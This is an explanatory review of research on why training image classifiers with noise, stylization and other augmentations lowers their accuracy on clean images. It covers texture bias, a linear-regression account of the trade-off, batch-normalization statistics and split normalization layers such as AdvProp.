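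Saikia and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks with AugMix on 100 ImageNet classes, with and without a penalty that pushes the first layer towards smooth outputs. The penalty is large when neighbouring values in those outputs differ a lot. It lowered the average error on corrupted images from 40.9% to 35.9%, but raised the error on clean images from 11.8% to 14.8%. Because both networks trained on the same kind of images, a gap between training and test images cannot explain the extra 3 points. The penalty may harm the first layer in other ways, but this is the best evidence that using less fine detail lowers a network's accuracy on clean images. Fine-tuning the AugMix network with Gaussian noise and blur, instead of using the penalty, raised the clean error to 13.2%.

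### Fog noise and contrast changes

If noise at high frequencies makes a network robust to high-frequency corruptions, noise at low frequencies might do the same for fog. Yin and colleagues tried this. They measured the average strength of the benchmark's fog corruption at each frequency and generated random noise with the same profile, which they called fog noise. Training on it made the network more robust to low-frequency waves, as intended, but less accurate on fog:

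| Fog severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 96.06% | 94.84% | 93.95% | 90.72% | 74.29% |
| Training with fog noise | 90.90% | 87.26% | 81.20% | 71.75% | 46.26% |

Clean accuracy probably dropped too. The mildest fog hardly affects the plain network, which scores 96.26% on clean images, so most of the 5-point gap at severity 1 probably isn't caused by fog.

Yin and colleagues suggest that a network can learn to ignore fine detail far more easily than coarse content, because natural images have most of their strength at low frequencies. Another likely reason is that fog noise matches fog only in its average strength at each frequency. Real fog also brightens a picture and flattens its contrast, but fog noise does not.

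Not every low-frequency augmentation fails this way. Changing the contrast also acts mainly on low frequencies, but when Saikia and colleagues fine-tuned their AugMix network with random contrast changes, accuracy improved on fog, frost and brightness while the clean error stayed at 11.8%. The worked example suggests why. A contrast change multiplies both features by the same positive number, which never alters the sign of the score, so the classifier's weights don't need to change. Noise makes a feature less reliable, so the weights do need to change. Clean accuracy seems to depend less on an alteration's frequency than on whether it destroys information.

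### Stylized images and small patches

Stylization is an extreme way to destroy texture. Stylized-ImageNet, the repainted dataset of Geirhos and colleagues, has only one version of each picture, so it adds no variety. A ResNet-50 trained only on these pictures reached 60.18% accuracy on ordinary ImageNet, 16 points below the 76.13% reached after ordinary training.

The researchers used BagNets to check that stylization had removed local clues. BagNets are versions of ResNet-50 that process an image only through small windows, 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide, and add up the evidence from all of them, so they cannot learn how distant parts of an object fit together. The table gives top-5 accuracy, the share of images for which the right class is among the model's five best guesses.

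| | Train and test on ordinary images | Train and test on stylized images | Train on stylized, test on ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9% | 79.0% | 82.6% |
| BagNet, 33-pixel windows | 86.4% | 48.9% | 53.0% |
| BagNet, 17-pixel windows | 80.3% | 29.3% | 32.6% |
| BagNet, 9-pixel windows | 70.0% | 10.0% | 10.9% |

A network that sees only 9 × 9 pixel windows reaches 70% accuracy on ordinary images, which strongly supports the claim that local detail predicts the class. These windows are nearly useless on stylized images, so stylizing removes most of that information. The full ResNet-50 lost much less accuracy because it could use larger shapes.

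The ResNet-50 trained on stylized images also scored higher on ordinary images than on new stylized ones, 82.6% against 79.0%, so ordinary images were evidently easier despite being absent from its training. Even so, the 16-point loss overstates the value of texture, because a network trained only on stylized images has no chance to learn what real textures indicate. The loss was only 1.54 points when the training set also included the ordinary images. A network trained on both kinds can apparently use texture where it is informative and largely do without it elsewhere.

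### Texture or local shape

Geirhos and colleagues drew a stronger conclusion, that ordinary ImageNet training makes networks classify mainly by texture. They tested this with cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Shape bias is the share of decisions that match the shape, among those that match either the shape or the texture. It was 22% for an ordinary ResNet-50, 81% for the one trained on stylized images, and 96% for people.

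Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute this reading. (CNNs are convolutional neural networks, which include ResNets.) They point out that cue-conflict images spread the second object's texture over the background, which gives it a larger area than the shape, and that the "texture" often includes pieces of outline. They removed one cue at a time instead of setting cues against each other. After a filter that smooths surfaces but preserves edges, a ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy. It kept only 28% when they cut the images into a 6 × 6 grid and shuffled the pieces.

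These pieces are about 37 pixels wide, larger than the windows with which a BagNet reaches 86.4%. The two results are compatible, because the BagNet figures show what a network can learn from small patches, while the shuffling test measures how an ordinary ResNet-50 uses them. Shuffling also creates false edges between the pieces, which may account for part of the drop. The smoothing test doesn't settle how much texture matters on ImageNet either, because Burgert and colleagues used 16 broad categories, mostly chose pictures that a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence, and removed only about half of the texture by their own measures. Texture probably matters more for telling apart ImageNet's many dog breeds. On balance, "local detail" is a safer name than "texture" for what the augmentation makes unreliable.

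A shift away from texture does not by itself determine how much clean accuracy is lost. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet and applied one augmentation at a time to half of the images:

| | Shape bias | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random crops only | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| Sobel filter (keeps edges) | 24.8% | 71.2% |
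| Gaussian blur | 25.2% | 75.8% |
| Colour distortion | 25.8% | 76.9% |
| Gaussian noise | 30.7% | 75.6% |

The Sobel filter, blur and colour distortion changed shape bias by about the same amount, but their effects on clean accuracy ranged from a loss of 5.4 points to a gain of 0.3. Noise increased shape bias the most and lowered clean accuracy by 1.0 point.

Hermann and colleagues describe a general trade-off between shape bias and ImageNet accuracy. As they added augmentations and trained for longer, shape bias rose to 62.2% and accuracy fell to 71.1%. But colour distortion, blur and noise together lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points, at a shape bias of 36.1%. The largest single drop, 2.4 points, came when they stopped using small random crops, which normally raise accuracy for separate reasons. Extending training from 90 to 270 epochs lowered accuracy by a further 0.9 points, so too little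 training does not explain the loss in that experiment.

Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, found that the network with the strongest shape bias of the three they compared was the least robust. They trained networks on 20 ImageNet classes, some with additional stylized images and some with edge maps, which are black-and-white outlines without texture. The edge-trained network followed the shape in 46 of 100 cue-conflict images and averaged 62.0% accuracy on corrupted images. The stylized network followed the shape in 34 and averaged 77.6%, and the plain network followed it in 11 and averaged 64.7%.

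All three networks also had a clean accuracy of about 87%, even though they relied on texture to very different degrees. The task was easy, though, with only twenty classes, and every network finished its training with ordinary images in the mix. Mummadi and colleagues also had to weight the edge maps at a hundredth of ordinary images in the loss, because a larger weight lowered clean accuracy.

### Whether the loss is necessary

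Nothing so far shows that a robust network has to be worse on clean images. In the worked example, the loss disappears once the weights can depend on the input, and a deep network is in principle flexible enough for that.

A network may not need new features to handle corrupted images. Mummadi and colleagues froze nearly all of a network trained on ordinary images and retrained only the scale and shift that its normalization layers apply to each feature, using images with the corruption in question. Accuracy rose from 43.0% to 77.3% on blurred images and from 61.3% to 82.7% on images with speckle noise. The original network therefore already computed features that survive corruption but gave them little weight. This is not a practical defence, because the researchers adapted the network to each corruption separately, but it does suggest that the difference between a "clean" and a "noisy"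 mode can be small.

As a crude substitute for switching, Saikia and colleagues averaged the predictions of two complete networks, one trained with the smoothness penalty, noise and blur, and the other with contrast changes. On the 100-class task the pair had a clean error of 11.7%, about the same as a single AugMix network, and its average error on corrupted images was 25.9% instead of 40.9%. But averaging two networks nearly always helps, and two ordinary AugMix networks together had a clean error of 10.9%, which is 0.8 points lower than the specialized pair's. On full ImageNet, with ResNet-50 networks that also trained with DeepAugment, the specialized pair did better than an ordinary pair on clean images too, with an error of 22.7% against 24.0%.

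The debate over whether the loss is unavoidable has taken place mostly in research on adversarial perturbations. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved that in a simple setting a classifier must give up clean accuracy to become robust to an attacker, and argued that robust classifiers learn fundamentally different features. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, replied that this trade-off is not inherent in real image datasets, because their classes are separated. A function that changes only slowly around each image could therefore classify both the clean and the perturbed versions correctly. They attribute the observed loss to training methods that fail to produce such functions or that generalize poorly.

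The case for an unavoidable loss is even weaker for random noise. Unlike an attacker's change, which can be too small to notice, strong noise is easy to detect, so a classifier can treat noisy and clean images differently. However, a network may not learn such a classifier from a limited number of images, which suggests a different explanation for the loss.

### Correct labels can still raise clean error

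Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues showed in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) that augmentation can raise clean error even when every label is correct and some choice of the model's weights predicts perfectly. They studied linear regression without noise, where each input x is a list of numbers and its target is xᵀθ\*, with θ\* the list of true weights. When several lists of weights fit the training data exactly, the learner picks the one with the smallest sum of squares. This rule stands in for a neural network's built-in preferences among the many ways it can fit its training set.

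Their simplest example has three weights. The numbers below are one choice that satisfies their condition.

In this example, the true weights are θ\* = (1, 0, 1), and the three inputs vary independently around zero in the test data, with variances λ₁ = 1, λ₂ = 10 and λ₃ = 1. If the learner's weights are off by d₁, d₂ and d₃, its average squared error is λ₁d₁² + λ₂d₂² + λ₃d₃². A mistake in the second weight therefore adds ten times as much to this error as an equal mistake in the first.

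In standard training, the only training example is x = (0, 0, 1), with target 1. This fixes the third weight at 1 but leaves the other two undetermined. The learner sets those two to 0, so its weights are (0, 0, 1). Only the first weight is wrong, by 1, and the test error is 1.

Augmented training adds the example (1, 1, 0). Its correct target is also 1, so it keeps the original label, as in image augmentation. To fit this example, the first two weights must add up to 1. The learner chooses the weights with the smallest sum of squares, which are (0.5, 0.5, 1). The first two are each wrong by 0.5, and the test error is (1 + 10)/4 = 2.75.

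The new example is accurate, and it improved the first weight. But it also moved the second weight away from its correct value of 0, in the direction where mistakes are most expensive. For positive θ₁\* + θ₂\*, the general condition for augmentation to do harm in this example is

λ₂(θ₁\* − 3θ₂\*) > λ₁(3θ₁\* − θ₂\*).

With the weights above, this condition reduces to λ₂ > 3λ₁. If the variances were equal, the same augmentation would lower the error from 1 to 0.5.

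For any number of weights, Raghunathan and colleagues proved that

standard error − augmented error = vᵀΣv + 2wᵀΣv.

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, v is the part of θ\* that the extra examples newly reveal, and w is the part that stays hidden. The first term is the benefit of the extra information and is never negative. The second is negative when the learner's estimate of the revealed part worsens its predictions along the hidden part. In the example, the terms are 2.75 and −4.5, which add up to −1.75, the same as 1 − 2.75.

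One more example, (0, 1, 0) with target 0, would determine all three weights and bring the error to zero. The main difference from the earlier example with shape and texture is that the same weights are right for all inputs here, and the loss comes from having too few examples to find them. In the earlier example, the loss persisted with unlimited data because a single fixed weight could not suit both kinds of input.

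The researchers looked for the same pattern in CIFAR-10 networks trained with adversarial perturbations. They used the full dataset and subsets as small as a fortieth of it, and found that adversarial training lowered clean accuracy less as the number of training images grew. All the networks fitted their training images almost perfectly, including the perturbed ones, so an inability to represent a robust classifier cannot explain the loss.

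It is uncertain how far this applies to corruption-style augmentation. In Yoo and Yoon's comparison, every method lowered accuracy on ImageNet, the largest dataset, while several raised it on the smaller ones, which seems to suggest the opposite. But ImageNet is also a harder task and has about 1,300 training images per class, against 5,000 for CIFAR-10, so it is unclear which dataset has more data relative to the difficulty of its task. A fair test would vary the number of images within one dataset while training with noise or stylization.

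### Unlabelled images as a remedy

If the learner goes wrong because it does not know which mistakes are expensive, unlabelled images can help, since the variances of the inputs do not depend on labels. Robust self-training is a method that makes use of this:

1. Train a standard network on the labelled clean images.
2. Let it label a large collection of unlabelled images.
3. Train a new network on both sets, with a loss on the clean images and another on their perturbed copies.

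The second network is trained to be robust while staying close to the first network's predictions on ordinary images. In the linear example, the method chooses, from all weights that fit both training examples, those whose predictions on unlabelled inputs differ least from the standard learner's. The first two weights must still add up to 1, but large values of the second input are common, so the method gives that input little weight. The resulting weights are (10/11, 1/11, 1), with a test error of 0.09, compared with 1 for standard training and 2.75 for plain augmentation. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that in noiseless linear regression, with unlimited unlabelled data, the clean error of robust self-training never exceeds that of the standard learner.

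In neural networks the remedy worked only partly at the usual attack strength. The researchers used 500,000 unlabelled images and a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, with adversarial perturbations that could change each pixel value by up to 8/255:

| | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial training | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Standard self-training | 96.4% | 0.3% |
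| Robust self-training | 91.8% | 58.5% |

Robust self-training recovered 4.5 of the 7.9 percentage points of clean-image accuracy that adversarial training had lost. It was still 4.6 points less accurate than standard self-training, which is the fairer baseline because it used the same unlabelled images. With smaller perturbations, robust self-training was more accurate on clean images than standard training without unlabelled data at every dataset size tested.

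The test closest to ordinary random augmentation used random rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with small shifts. These raised clean accuracy from 94.6% to 95.1%, and robust self-training raised it further to 95.8%. Because the rotations alone did not lower clean accuracy, this result does not show whether unlabelled images would offset the loss from Gaussian noise or stylization.

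## Batch-normalization statistics that do not match clean images

Clean accuracy depends on the means and variances stored in batch-normalization layers, which the optimizer does not adjust, as well as on the learned weights. If these statistics describe augmented images, clean features reach the next layer on the wrong scale, and the network may make errors even though its weights are fine. Such a loss would be easy to repair, since one can replace the statistics without retraining the network.

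### How batch normalization works

A batch-normalization layer rescales each feature inside a network. For a feature value x, it computes

y = γ · (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β,

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

During training, μ and σ² are the batch statistics, which are the feature's mean and variance over all images in the current batch and all positions in those images. At test time the layer uses running statistics instead, so that the prediction for one picture does not depend on which other pictures arrive with it. The layer updates these after every training batch:

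running mean ← λ · running mean + (1 − λ) · batch mean,

and likewise for the variance, with λ often set to 0.9. At that setting, about 90% of the weight falls on the last 22 batches, so the stored values mostly describe the images that the network saw last.

The optimizer learns the affine parameters, the scale γ and the shift β, like any other weight, and they are the same in training and testing. Gradient descent does not use the running statistics, as Wu and Johnson (2021) point out in *Rethinking "Batch" in BatchNorm*, so you can recompute them after training by passing images through the network with its weights fixed. Wu and Johnson found that 1,000 to 10,000 images are enough on ImageNet.

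### Statistics of a mixture

Suppose that a share p of the images is augmented. A feature has mean μ₁ and variance σ₁² on clean images, and mean μ₂ and variance σ₂² on augmented ones. Its mean over the mixture is

μ = (1 − p)μ₁ + pμ₂.

The variance is the average of x² minus the square of this mean. Since x² averages σ₁² + μ₁² on clean images and σ₂² + μ₂² on augmented ones, this gives

σ² = (1 − p)σ₁² + pσ₂² + p(1 − p)(μ₂ − μ₁)².

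The last term appears because the two groups have different centres, which spreads the mixture out further.

Suppose a feature has mean 0 and variance 1 on clean images, and mean 1 and variance 4 on augmented images. If half of the images are augmented, the mixture has mean 0.5 and variance 0.5 + 2 + 0.25 = 2.75, so its standard deviation is 1.66. After normalization with the mixture's mean and standard deviation, but before scaling by γ and shifting by β, the feature on clean images has mean (0 − 0.5)/1.66 = −0.30 and standard deviation 1/1.66 = 0.60, instead of 0 and 1.

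In *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) suspected that training on clean and adversarial images together lowers clean accuracy partly because batch normalization mixes their statistics. They therefore gave each kind of image its own normalization layers. The mismatch hypothesis extends this idea to augmentation in general.

### What the hypothesis predicts

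The size of the error in the stored statistics depends on how the images are fed to the network. The table continues the example and gives the clean feature's mean and standard deviation after normalization.

| How the network trains | Stored mean and variance | Clean feature in training | Clean feature in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every image is augmented | 1 and 4 | does not occur | −0.50 and 0.50 |
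| Clean and augmented images alternate in separate batches | 0.5 and 2.5 | 0 and 1 | −0.32 and 0.63 |
| Clean and augmented images share each batch | 0.5 and 2.75 | −0.30 and 0.60 | −0.30 and 0.60 |

If every training image is augmented, the stored statistics describe augmented images rather than the clean ones used at test time. The effect could be large because many networks follow normalization with a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. If the feature is normally distributed, γ = 1 and β = 0, half of its values pass through the ReLU unchanged during training. With the stored mean of 1, only 16% of clean values do so in testing. If this hypothesis is right, recomputing the statistics on clean images should reduce the loss of clean accuracy.

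With separate batches, the network trains on correctly scaled clean features, because each batch is normalized with its own mean and variance. The problem arises only in testing, when the layer switches to running averages that blend both kinds of batch. (The stored variance is 2.5 rather than 2.75 because averaging the variances of separate batches leaves out the difference between their means.) Recomputing the statistics on clean images should help here too, and would restore the conditions under which the weights learned to classify clean images.

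When each batch contains both clean and augmented images, the normalization statistics match between training and testing. Recomputing them on clean images alone would create a mismatch, so it should leave clean accuracy unchanged or lower it. Any harm must come from the compromise of sharing one set of statistics between both kinds of image. The affine parameters can undo that compromise for one kind, but not for both. With γ = 1.66 and β = 0.5, the clean feature returns to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, while the augmented one has mean 1 and standard deviation 2.

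Real training can fall between these set-ups. For example, Yin and colleagues varied the noise strength from batch to batch, so each training batch had its own scale and the running statistics averaged over all of them.

### Recomputing the statistics on clean images

The direct test is simple:

1. Train a network with the augmentation and measure its clean accuracy.
2. Freeze all weights, including γ and β.
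3. Pass several thousand clean training images through the network and replace the running statistics with the values computed from them.
4. Measure clean accuracy again.

Any rise in clean accuracy is the part of the loss that came from the stored statistics. A careful test would also recompute the statistics on augmented images, since more exact estimates can raise accuracy by themselves. In one of Wu and Johnson's ordinary ImageNet runs, recomputation lowered the final error from 24.0% to 23.7%.

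In *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, Xie and Yuille (2019) trained a ResNet-152 on ImageNet using only adversarial images. It reached 62.3% clean accuracy, compared with 78.9% after ordinary training. They then fine-tuned only the batch-normalization layers on clean images for a few epochs, which raised clean accuracy to 73% and recovered 10.7 of the 16.6 lost points without changing the convolutional filters.

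Not all of that can safely be credited to the statistics, because fine-tuning a batch-normalization layer normally changes γ and β as well. Mummadi and colleagues' experiment with corrupted images showed that retraining those parameters alone can change accuracy a great deal. Xie and Yuille also used adversarial perturbations rather than common corruptions. Still, their result makes it plausible that a good part of the loss from fully augmented training comes from the normalization layers.

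*Revisiting consistency for semi-supervised semantic segmentation* (2021) provides a cleaner comparison for separate batches. It describes networks trained to give matching predictions for a clean image and a copy with altered colours and warped geometry. In one version, both kinds of image updated the running statistics, and in the other, only clean images did. Both versions used batch statistics during training, so the change did not affect how the weights were trained.

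If the hypothesis is right, updating the statistics only on clean images should help. On Cityscapes, a street-scene dataset in which the network labels every pixel, these updates raised the score (the overlap between predicted and true regions) by 0.3 to 1.4 points at half resolution but lowered it by 0.1 to 1.1 points at full resolution. On CIFAR-10 they made little difference. Some of these changes may be chance, since full-resolution scores typically varied by 0.4 to 1.0 points between data splits, but there is no sign of a large, consistent loss from blended statistics. Noise or stylization might shift the features more than these perturbations did.

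### A loss without changed statistics

Augmentation can also lower clean accuracy when it cannot change the stored statistics. Dolgov (2026), in *Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification*, trained networks to estimate a spacecraft's position and orientation from rendered pictures. The networks started from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, and the augmentation combined brightness and contrast changes with glare, blur, noise and erased patches. Dolgov measured the networks' rotation error in radians on rendered pictures without augmentation.

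In one set-up, Dolgov trained only a small output network, and the ResNet kept its ImageNet statistics throughout. Augmentation still raised the error, which averaged 1.03 radians without it, by 0.13 to 0.17 radians on each of three seeds. In the other set-up, Dolgov also trained the last stage of the ResNet, so that stage's running statistics were updated on the augmented images. The error hardly changed, from 0.317 without augmentation to 0.322 with it.

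Accuracy on clean images fell when the batch-normalization statistics stayed fixed but not when they changed, the opposite of what the hypothesis suggests. A likely reason for the loss is that the small output network was not flexible enough to handle both clean and augmented features. The experiment covers only one architecture and one task, pose estimation rather than classification, but it shows that accuracy on clean images can fall even when the stored statistics do not change.

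Dolgov also found that better-matched statistics can make a network worse. Recomputing all of the pretrained ResNet's statistics on the rendered training pictures, with its weights fixed, raised the error on similar pictures from 1.03 to 1.39 radians, even with a newly trained output network. This may be because recomputation scales every feature to the same spread, which amplifies features that barely respond to spacecraft and carry mostly noise. If a direct test of recomputation failed to raise clean accuracy, it would show that recomputation is not a remedy, but the old statistics might still be harmful.

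### Clean images on a compromise scale

For batches that contain both kinds of image, the best evidence again involves adversarial perturbations. In *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a ResNet-18 on equal proportions of clean and adversarial CIFAR-10 images. Clean accuracy was 88.06% with shared batch normalization. It rose to 94.74% when clean images had their own γ and β but were still normalized with the mixed statistics. Separating the statistics as well added only 0.17 points, so the mixed statistics evidently caused little of the loss in clean accuracy.

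When Zhang and colleagues doubled the maximum change per pixel from 8/255 to 16/255, the clean accuracy of the network with shared normalization rose from 88.06% to 93.70%. This is unexpected, because a larger perturbation should pull the mixed statistics further from the clean ones and so lower clean accuracy more. That network had almost no resistance to a strong attack (0.48% accuracy), so it may have avoided this conflict by not learning to be robust.

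These results may carry over to noise better than expected. Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference between the shifts in statistics caused by adversarial perturbations and by random noise of the same magnitude.

### Adapting to corrupted images

There is much more evidence for the reverse situation, in which a network trained on clean images is given corrupted ones. Li, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Revisiting Batch Normalization For Practical Domain Adaptation*, proposed re-estimating the statistics whenever a network is used on a new kind of data. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness*, applied this to the corruption benchmarks. For each corruption and severity, they passed 32 unlabelled corrupted images through the network and stored the resulting means and variances. This raised an ordinary ResNet-50's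 accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 48.7% without changing its weights.

Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, blended old and new statistics to cope with small samples. With n test images, the mean becomes

μ = (N · μ_train + n · μ_test) / (N + n),

and the variance follows the same rule. N is a pseudo sample size, which sets how many images the training statistics count for. If N = 32 and there are 32 test images, both sources have equal weight. N = 0 ignores the training statistics, and a very large N ignores the test images.

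The benefit of re-estimation depends on the corruption. Benz and colleagues compared a small ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with networks trained on each corruption, at medium severity:

| | Stored statistics | Re-estimated statistics | Trained on the corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 33.41% | 62.26% | 87.55% |
| Contrast changes | 80.56% | 80.62% | 91.57% |
| JPEG compression | 76.14% | 68.81% | 86.37% |
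| Brightness changes | 90.44% | 82.64% | 91.59% |

New statistics closed about half of the gap to a network trained on noise when the images were noisy, but they lowered accuracy by almost 8 points on brighter images. Estimates from so few images are imprecise, and that imprecision can outweigh the better match when the old statistics were nearly right. This is a good reason to use thousands of images in the direct test.

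The noise result shows that wrong statistics can cause many errors when the images change, but it does not show that they cause the loss of accuracy on clean images, because the effect may not be as large in the other direction. Clean features normalized with statistics from noisy images may well be easier to classify than noisy features normalized with statistics from clean images. For example, the ResNet-50 that Geirhos and colleagues trained only on stylized images did better on ordinary images than on new stylized ones, although its stored statistics described stylized images.

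Benz and colleagues also raised the ImageNet-C accuracy of a network trained with AugMix from 48.3% to 56.7% by re-estimating its batch-normalization statistics. This shows that the stored statistics did not fit the corrupted images, but they could still have fitted clean images well.

The reverse of the direct test would be more informative. It would take a network trained on clean images, replace its batch-normalization statistics with ones computed from augmented images, and measure the loss in clean accuracy. Mintun and colleagues replaced the statistics in this way, but to study corruption error. They found that this error still correlated with how closely the augmentation resembled the corruption, although less strongly than after full training on the augmented images. Changing the statistics alone thus seems to reproduce part of augmentation's effect on robustness, but this finding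 does not show whether it also reproduces the loss on clean images.

### Networks without running statistics

Layer normalization, which is standard in vision transformers, computes a mean and variance for each image from that image's features alone. Group normalization does the same within groups of features. Neither method stores running statistics or uses other images in the batch. If a network that uses these methods instead of batch normalization becomes less accurate on clean images after augmented training, mismatched running statistics cannot be the reason.

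Networks without batch normalization can also lose clean accuracy, as Kirichenko and colleagues' vision transformer did under very strong RandAugment. Xie and Yuille trained a ResNet-152 with group normalization on clean and adversarial images together, and it reached 67.5% clean accuracy, more than 11 points below the ordinary batch-normalized network. The fair baseline would be a group-normalized network trained only on clean images, but group and batch normalization usually give similar accuracy, so training on adversarial images probably caused most of the gap.

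Rebuffi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training*, trained networks on clean and adversarial images together. With a single set of normalization layers, robustness fell almost to zero, whether the network used batch, layer or group normalization. Giving each kind of image its own γ and β prevented this. However, Xie and Yuille's group-normalized network kept 39% accuracy under a strong attack without separate layers, so the drop does not always occur. Both results concern robustness more than clean accuracy, but they suggest that a conflict between the two kinds of image can arise without batch statistics.

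This does not rule out the mismatch hypothesis for networks that use batch normalization, where wrong statistics could add to other causes of the loss. If layer-normalized networks lost less clean accuracy, that would not confirm the hypothesis either, because the choice of normalization also changes what the weights learn. Asgari Taghanaki, Gholami and colleagues (2022) found in *Counterbalancing Teacher* that removing batch normalization lowered the error on corrupted images but raised it on clean ones across a wide range of architectures.

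They explain this with the kind of linear regression that Raghunathan and colleagues studied, in which the learner picks the smallest weights that fit the data. Without normalization, it minimizes the sum of θᵢ², where θᵢ is the weight on feature i. With normalization, it minimizes the sum of sᵢ²θᵢ², where sᵢ is the feature's standard deviation in the training data, so it favours features that vary little. Adding noise to a feature during training increases sᵢ and would therefore steer the learner away from that feature. Batch normalization could thus contribute to the loss of clean accuracy by changing the weights, and recomputing the running statistics afterwards would not undo that change.

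## Separate normalization layers for augmented images

A network can have separate normalization layers for clean and augmented images while sharing all its other weights. At test time it uses only the normalization layers for clean images. Training with separate layers also changes what the shared weights learn, whereas recomputing the running statistics after training leaves the weights unchanged.

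Xie and Yuille used this design in adversarial training after finding that adversarial images produced larger running means and variances than clean ones. Xie and colleagues then turned it into AdvProp, which uses adversarial images to raise clean accuracy. The best-known results concern adversarial perturbations, but later studies applied the design to noise, waves and other ordinary augmentations.

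### One training step of AdvProp

AdvProp calls the two sets the main and the auxiliary layers. One training step runs as follows:

1. Take a batch of clean images.
2. Run the network with its auxiliary layers and search for small pixel changes that raise the training loss. This gives an adversarial copy of each image.
3. Pass the clean batch through the network with the main layers and compute the loss.
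4. Pass the adversarial batch through the same network with the auxiliary layers and compute the loss again.
5. Add the two losses and update the weights.

The shared weights learn from both batches, but each normalization layer gets its scale γ, shift β and running statistics from only one kind of image. The finished network omits the auxiliary layers, so it is no larger or slower than an ordinary one. Training takes more computation because every step processes two batches and generates the attack.

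The ResNet-50 experiment on ImageNet is informative because it includes a network trained on the same two kinds of image with only one set of normalization layers. The attack could change each pixel value by up to 4/255.

| ResNet-50 training | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|
| Clean images only | 76.7% |
| Clean and adversarial images, shared layers | 73.5% |
| Clean and adversarial images, separate layers (AdvProp) | 77.1% |

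Training on adversarial images lowered clean accuracy by 3.2 points when they shared normalization layers with clean images, but raised it by 0.4 points when they had separate layers. This gain is small, but it is larger than the usual variation between seeds, and three deeper ResNets gained as well. The 3.6-point difference between the two adversarially trained networks is far too large to be due to chance.

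The normalization layers contain very few of a network's weights, but they can affect its accuracy by several points. The auxiliary set adds only 0.5% to the parameters of EfficientNet-B7, a large convolutional network. Xie and colleagues tested EfficientNet-B0, the smallest network in the same family, on clean images with each set in turn. Accuracy was 77.1% with the main layers and 73.7% with the auxiliary ones, although every other weight was the same.

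### Ordinary augmentation on the auxiliary branch

Merchant, Zoph and Cubuk (2020), in *Does Data Augmentation Benefit from Split BatchNorms?*, tested whether the same design helps with ordinary augmentation. They copied each batch, altered the two copies differently, and sent one through the main normalization layers and the other through the auxiliary ones. The training loss was the average of the losses on the two copies. Most of their experiments trained a WideResNet-28-2 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, and each figure is a mean over 10 runs.

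They first used RandAugment on the auxiliary branch and varied the augmentation on the main branch. The baseline, a network with one set of normalization layers trained only on RandAugment images, reached 95.8% accuracy. The table also gives each main-branch augmentation's affinity, which measures how much less accurate a plainly trained network is on the altered images. Cutout blanks out a square of the image and is used here in addition to flips and crops.

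| Images on the main branch | Affinity (points) | Change in clean accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.0 | −1.6 |
| Flips | −0.8 | +0.1 |
| Flips and crops | −2.7 | +0.1 |
| AugMix | −12.7 | +0.3 |
| Cutout | −16.1 | +0.5 |
| RandAugment | −25.0 | 0.0 |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.2 | −25.7 | −0.3 |

Unaltered images were the worst choice for the main branch, although they match the test images exactly and should have been the best if mismatched normalization were the main problem. Merchant and colleagues suspect overfitting. Without even flips or crops, the main branch receives the same 50,000 pictures in every epoch, and the network can memorize them. The main layers then suit memorized pictures rather than new ones. Random flips alone removed the whole 1.6-point drop, which supports this explanation.

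Cutout gave the largest gain on the main branch, although its images were not the closest to the test images (its affinity is −16.1 points). Variety evidently matters on the main branch too, but harsh noise there still lowers accuracy. Merchant and colleagues therefore recommend weak augmentation (flips, crops and Cutout) on the main branch and strong augmentation on the auxiliary one. Compared with RandAugment alone, this raised accuracy from 78.3% to 79.2% on CIFAR-100 with the same architecture, and from 77.6% to 77.9% on ImageNet with a ResNet-50.

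AdvProp provides a partial counterexample to the result with unaltered images. By default, its "clean" images were already altered with AutoAugment, a set of strong alterations chosen by automated search. When Xie and colleagues gave the AutoAugment images a third set of layers and kept the main layers for images without AutoAugment, EfficientNet-B0's accuracy rose from 77.6% to 77.9%. The two results are compatible because ImageNet training normally includes random crops and flips even without AutoAugment, and its 1.28 million pictures are much harder to memorize than CIFAR-10's 50,000.

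### Gaussian noise and an unclear baseline

The experiment most relevant to corruption-style augmentation put noise on the auxiliary branch. Merchant and colleagues compared networks that used each strong augmentation with a single set of layers against networks that also had a weakly augmented main branch:

| Strong augmentation | One set of layers | With a weakly augmented main branch |
|---|---|---|
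| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.2 | 93.2% | 95.2% |
| Adversarial noise | 94.7% | 95.2% |
| AugMix | 94.8% | 95.7% |
| RandAugment | 95.8% | 96.3% |

The gain was largest for noise, at 2.0 points. Whether this eliminated the whole loss of clean accuracy depends on the baseline, which the study labels inconsistently. Its main results list 93.8% for flips and crops and 94.9% for Cutout, but its ablation, which adds the components one at a time, lists 94.9% for "flips and crops". The ablation's label probably omits Cutout, since RandAugment's usual baseline includes it.

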